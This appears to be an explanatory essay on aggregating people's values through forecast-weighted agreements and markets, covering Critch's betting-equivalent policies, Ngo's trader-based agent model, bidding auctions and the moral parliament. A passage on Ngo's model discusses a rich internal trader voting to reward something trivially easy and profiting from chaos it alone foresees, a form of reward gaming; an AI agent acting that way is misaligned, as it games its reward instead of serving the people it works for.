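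The preference for simple statements doesn't remove it. The constant $C$ in the bound can differ from one logical inductor to another, and prices of 90 cents and 10 cents can both satisfy the bound. Even if simplicity did determine the price, Ann and Ben would have no obvious reason to accept the result. "Grow as much fruit as possible" is shorter than a statement of most things people care about, and its length in bits depends on the programming language.

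Suppose the independent claim is "the meadow is the best use of the field", which Ben supports and Ann opposes. Each day, Ben buys one share for every dollar by which the price is below 90 cents, and Ann sells one for every dollar by which it is above 10 cents. If they are the only traders with much money, the price stays at 50 cents while both can still trade. They exchange 0.4 of a share a day, and each puts 20 cents at risk. If Ben starts with $60 and Ann with $30, her money runs out after about 150 days, and the price then rises to 90 cents or more. Ben started with only twice Ann's money, but he ends up almost entirely determining the price. The logarithmic bettors in the rain market would at least have produced an average of their views weighted by wealth.

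Choosing budgets therefore poses the same problem as choosing weights. Someone has to decide how many dollars Ann gets, just as someone has to decide how much a unit of her utility counts in Harsanyi's sum. Further trading won't correct a bad decision, because the side that is wrong about an independent claim, if there is such a side, never loses money through a proof. Ann and Ben could make people earn their budgets by trading on provable statements first, but skill at arithmetic is no better a qualification for choosing between orchards and meadows than skill at predicting rain.

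The reply to Ngo said that people's priors are as hard to compare as their values, and for independent statements this is right. Mathematicians who ran such a market would face the same arbitrary choice of budgets. But they can leave an independent statement open and work out what follows from it and what follows from its negation. Ann and Ben don't have this option, because they can't both dig the field and leave it alone in the same year.

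## Can people stake their influence over values instead?

Ann and Ben could bet on whether the field drains, which a test hole would settle, and stake their say over the field's future instead of dollars. They would then never need to set odds on a claim about value, such as whether a meadow is the best use of the field, which nothing can settle. Critch proved that any efficient agreement between people with different forecasts works like a bet of this kind, even if they don't think of it as gambling.

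### The bet inside an efficient agreement

Suppose Ann and Ben choose a policy before they dig the test hole, with a response $\pi(o)$ to each observation $o$ they might make. As before, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities on their own forecasts, and we can split this sum by observation:

$$\sum_o \Big( w_A P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A \mid o, \pi(o)] + w_B P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B \mid o, \pi(o)] \Big).$$

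What they do if a hole drains affects only the term for that observation, so they can maximise each term separately. In each term, Ann's utility has the weight $w_AP_A(o)$, her starting weight times the probability she gave to what they have now seen. If they face several decisions, the same argument works backwards from the last one, with $o$ standing for everything they have observed so far. If their forecasts agree, the probabilities cancel and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights.

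Suppose Ann and Ben can line the hole or pump it dry for free, so every use of the field is possible whatever the ground is like. They can also split the field between orchard and meadow, and each of them values the split at 5.5. Ann puts the probability of draining at 0.75, Ben puts it at 0.25, and their starting weights are equal. The last two columns show the weighted sum of their utilities, using the weights they have after seeing the hole.

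| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Score if the hole drains | Score if it fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 7 | 2 | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| Half and half | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Meadow | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 6.75 |

They therefore plant an orchard if the hole drains and keep the meadow if it fills. Before they dig, Ann expects 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3, or 6, and Ben expects 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8, or 6.5. Both prefer this to splitting the field. No fixed weights would produce the same policy. They would always keep the meadow if Ann had less than 50% of the weight, always split the field if she had between 50% and 70%, and always plant the orchard if she had more than 70%. Splitting the field ties with keeping the meadow at exactly 50% and with planting the orchard at exactly 70%, but the orchard and the meadow never tie for first place.

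In Critch's example, Alice and Bob are sharing a cake, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the whole cake goes to whoever is right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

The weights change by the same factors as Kelly bettors' money, and they can become very unequal. Suppose the agreement covers ten springs, the ground drains in all of them, and neither person changes their forecast. Ann's weight is then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times Ben's. People who update their forecasts as they learn lose much less weight. Suppose Ann revises her forecast as if she had already seen the ground drain in three of four springs, and Ben revises his as if he had seen it drain in one of four. After the same ten springs, Ann's weight is only 66 times Ben's.

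### Regret and dishonesty

If the hole drains, Ben gets an orchard worth 2 to him when he could have had half a meadow. If it fills, Ann gets a meadow worth 3 to her and has the same complaint. Both know when they sign the deal that one of them will regret it.

Desai, Critch and Russell observed this in a simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Their program moves around a grid on behalf of two owners. The first owner wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach another goal and believes that a fifth of moves fail. In a world where every move succeeded, the program set out for the second owner's goal, but after eight successes in a row it turned toward the first owner's. The first owner had been certain of such a run, while the second had given it a probability of about 17%, so the run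 shifted the odds about sixfold in the first owner's favor.

The researchers also used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate what the losing owner would expect at each step. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the program changed course, then fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so they immediately and permanently lost all influence. Desai and colleagues warn that a losing owner may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, likewise say that such contracts might help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still uphold them after the bets have settled.

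The theorem also assumes that Ann and Ben know each other's forecasts and still disagree. If Ben disagrees only because he lacks information that Ann has, he should learn from her instead of betting against her. Critch suggests that people might trade information for weight, but doesn't say how. The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights either, and even a policy that maximises Ann's utility and ignores Ben's can be efficient.

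Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem, although one reviewer of the grid paper thought the scheme would discourage cheating because it rewards accurate forecasts (NIPS 2018). A small change to the field example shows how Ann can gain by misreporting her belief. If she starts with twice Ben's weight and honestly reports 0.75, the policy is the same as before. If she reports 0.6 instead, she still has enough weight to get the orchard when the hole drains, and now has enough to get half an orchard when it fills. Her expected utility under her true belief rises from 6 to about 6.6. Unlike extra dollars in a market, which Ann could always use, influence beyond what she needs to get the orchard is wasted, so she gains by moving it to the case where she needs it.

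### Paying for votes

In Ngo's later model, traders can buy influence. It is a rough model of a single rational agent made up of internal traders, who "bet on beliefs, auction actions, vote on values, and merge minds". The traders earn money by predicting what the agent will observe, and by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on control of the agent's actions for a limited time, on votes, and on the computation they need. By voting, they decide which actions earn reward and which states of the world count as valuable. Traders who do similar computations can save money by merging, though Ngo said he didn't know how merging would work in general.

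If Ann is one of these traders, she can win money by predicting rain and spend it on votes for orchards. In Ngo's model, she can save up for the decisions she cares about most, whereas under Critch's agreement, her influence on each decision follows automatically from her record of predictions.

Ngo expected the traders who earn the most to dominate the agent's values, and to vote for values stated in the concepts they already use for prediction, since using a second set would take more effort. If Ann forecasts with rainfall and soil moisture, she will find it easier to vote for moist soil than for a beautiful view. The model therefore favours values that are easy to state in the concepts used for successful forecasts, whether or not they matter most to anyone.

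One commenter objected that a trader could get rich, vote to reward something very easy, and keep collecting the reward. Ngo replied that people do behave like this, for example when they join a cult and then look for evidence that it is right, so a model of agents shouldn't rule it out entirely. He also gave reasons why it wouldn't happen by default:

- If a reward is easy to earn, other traders will bid for control of the actions that earn it. The price of control then rises, so the rich trader has to reward something that only it can do.
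- Votes should have diminishing returns. Ngo suggested quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, so a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes.
- Other traders can still earn money by predicting observations. The rich trader could prevent this by keeping the agent somewhere dull and predictable, but most of the others would vote against that.

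The commenter wasn't fully persuaded, because a trader who already has most of the money can keep its lead on an easy task even if others do it equally well. The commenter thought the agent would have to experiment at random or give money to random traders to prevent this. The second and third of Ngo's defences also work best while no single trader has most of the wealth.

Another commenter pointed out that a trader who controls actions and profits from predictions has an incentive to create chaos that only they can foresee. Suppose Ann controls a sprinkler and secretly tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run it at noon. Everyone else puts the chance at 50%. If she can buy 100 shares in the right answer at 50 cents each, she makes $50 a day to spend on votes. Voters could decide not to reward this behaviour, but she would still keep her trading profits. The other traders could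 refuse to bet on anything she controls, but then the market would stop forecasting the sprinkler.

The same thread raised the question of where values come from. One commenter thought that real learning needs a fixed source of reward. Ngo said he would represent this by subsidising some traders. For instance, people seem to have a built-in concern for social status, so the model could include a trader who cares about status and starts with a lot of money. This makes the model more realistic, but whoever sets the subsidies has already decided much of what the agent will value.

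### Bidding for control

Ngo based the auction on *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which develops a theory for agents that can't work out every consequence of their options. The agent faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. Its advisers are simple programs, and for each decision, every program recommends an option and promises a certain reward from it.

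1. Each program bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every program gets a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each program's allowances add up without limit over time.

Suppose a program has 2 units of money, always promises 0.9 and always delivers 0.5. Ignoring allowances, its money falls to 1.6, 1.2 and then 0.8 over its first three wins. It can then bid only 0.8, which leaves it with 0.5 after the fourth win. From then on it can bid only 0.5, which is what it delivers.

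This protects the agent from exaggerated promises, because the winning bids can exceed the rewards only by as much as the allowances pay for. With an allowance of $1/(ni^2)$ for program $i$ in round $n$, the average excess over the first thousand rounds is at most about 0.012. The allowances also stop the agent from permanently dismissing an idea after some bad luck. A program that keeps promising more than the winning bid will eventually have enough money to win again. The agent can reject it forever only if its rewards when tested fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

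Oesterheld and colleagues apply the theory to a choice between a certain 0.6 and a payment equal to some very distant binary digit of pi. An agent that can't predict such digits better than chance learns to take the 0.6. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward for the current decision. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an older design in which the winning bidder pays whoever controlled the agent at the previous step. Someone who drains the field can then earn money from whoever wants to plant it, so useful preparation is profitable even without an immediate reward.

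In all these auctions, the rewards come from outside the auction. Oesterheld and colleagues take them as given, while in Ngo's model the vote supplies them. The programs have no preferences, but Ann does, and she might bid more than the reward because she wants the orchard. Overbidding would cost her money, so she couldn't do it forever, but Ben would have to live with whatever she planted in the meantime. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention that consumers who bid for the states they want could replace the reward. Ann and Ben could be those consumers, but then each would have influence in proportion to their money.

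### Drawing a ballot

Ngo's original sketch recommended a rule for the vote from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021). The paper considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes it as under-specified, and Newberry and Ord fill one of the gaps with a voting rule. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as if one ballot were drawn at random.

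Suppose Ann has 60% of the ballots and Ben has 40%. Under majority rule, Ann gets her orchard and has no reason to offer Ben anything. Under a random draw, she expects 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3, or 5.4, and Ben expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8, or 4.4. Both do better if they put all their ballots on splitting the field, which gives each of them 5.5. The draw protects Ben from a permanent majority and gives Ann a reason to compromise.

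It also removes the incentive to exaggerate on the ballot. If nobody makes deals, a ballot matters only when it is the one drawn, so Ann does best by naming her real favourite. Multiplying her utilities by five doesn't help her. For the same reason, a moral theory can't take over the parliament by assigning enormous importance to everything. But Ann could still bluff in the negotiations by pretending that half an orchard is worthless to her.

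Newberry and Ord illustrate the bargaining with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that includes vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. Pork pie is the best option under the most likely theory, while linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

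A random draw can still select something that almost everyone dislikes. Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate as if a draw will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. This works for imaginary delegates, who needn't know that there is no draw, but Ann and Ben would soon notice. The parliament can also make a series of separate decisions that is worse than some other series according to every theory, because delegates can't concede one decision in return for getting their way on a later one. Considering a whole lifetime's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do it.

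Sometimes the group can divide the resource instead of drawing lots. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

Neither the draw nor the split determines how many ballots Ann should have. In the moral parliament, a person's beliefs about morality determine the number of delegates, but no observation corrects those beliefs. Under Ngo's later model, Ann's predictions about rain would determine how many ballots she gets.

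### Should accuracy buy power?

The main argument for letting accurate forecasters gain power over ends is that people would agree to it. If Ann and Ben refuse to stake their influence, each expects a result they consider worse. Neither has to accept that the other's tastes are better, and the deal treats them symmetrically before they dig the hole. It also penalizes careless opinions about the ground with a likely loss of influence.

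There is also an argument from competence. If Ben wants a meadow because he thinks it will attract songbirds, and he has always been wrong about birds, the group should give less weight to his wish for a meadow. His mistakes are no reason to care less about his love of songbirds, but both Critch's weights and Ngo's money also reduce his influence over how much the group values songbirds.

Critch notes that this is odd, since the weights behave like beliefs about the imaginary coin toss that decides whose forecast and whose utilities are correct. People often consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" like this, but an agent that followed the policy might still feel that it was discovering the answer to a moral question. If Ann and Ben both interpreted the test hole this way, they would conclude from some dry soil that orchards are better than meadows, which the hole gives them no reason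 to believe.

Ann and Ben's agreement is also weaker support for the bet than it seems. Ann prefers the bet to splitting the field only if she thinks the ground has at least a 62.5% chance of draining, and Ben prefers it only if he thinks the chance is below about 42%. No single forecast would make the bet attractive to both, so the bet fails the no-betting test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler. People may be entitled to make such bets with their own money, but an outsider who wanted to benefit both Ann and Ben would have little reason to recommend this one.

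One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would accept an efficient agreement that treated them unfairly, since they often choose a fairer one that leaves everybody with less. Ann and Ben could try to limit the unfairness by agreeing that neither person's share of the weight will fall below a third. They would then split the field instead of planting an orchard if the hole drained, but would still choose a meadow if it filled. Without the chance that Ben loses badly, Ann would expect only about 4.9 from the bet, so she would rather split the field from the start.

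Consent is also harder to obtain outside a two-person contract. Dora, who lives next door, never signed anything, and whoever inherits the field will have had no chance to bet. In a large society, the people with the best instruments and the most computing power would tend to win, and they could use their winnings to protect their lead. Staking influence is therefore much easier to defend as something informed people may agree to among themselves than as a general rule for deciding whose values should count.

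Ann and Ben could instead bet dollars on the test hole and keep equal ballots on the field. They might give up some of the gains they expect from staking influence, but whoever lost the bet would still have a ballot.
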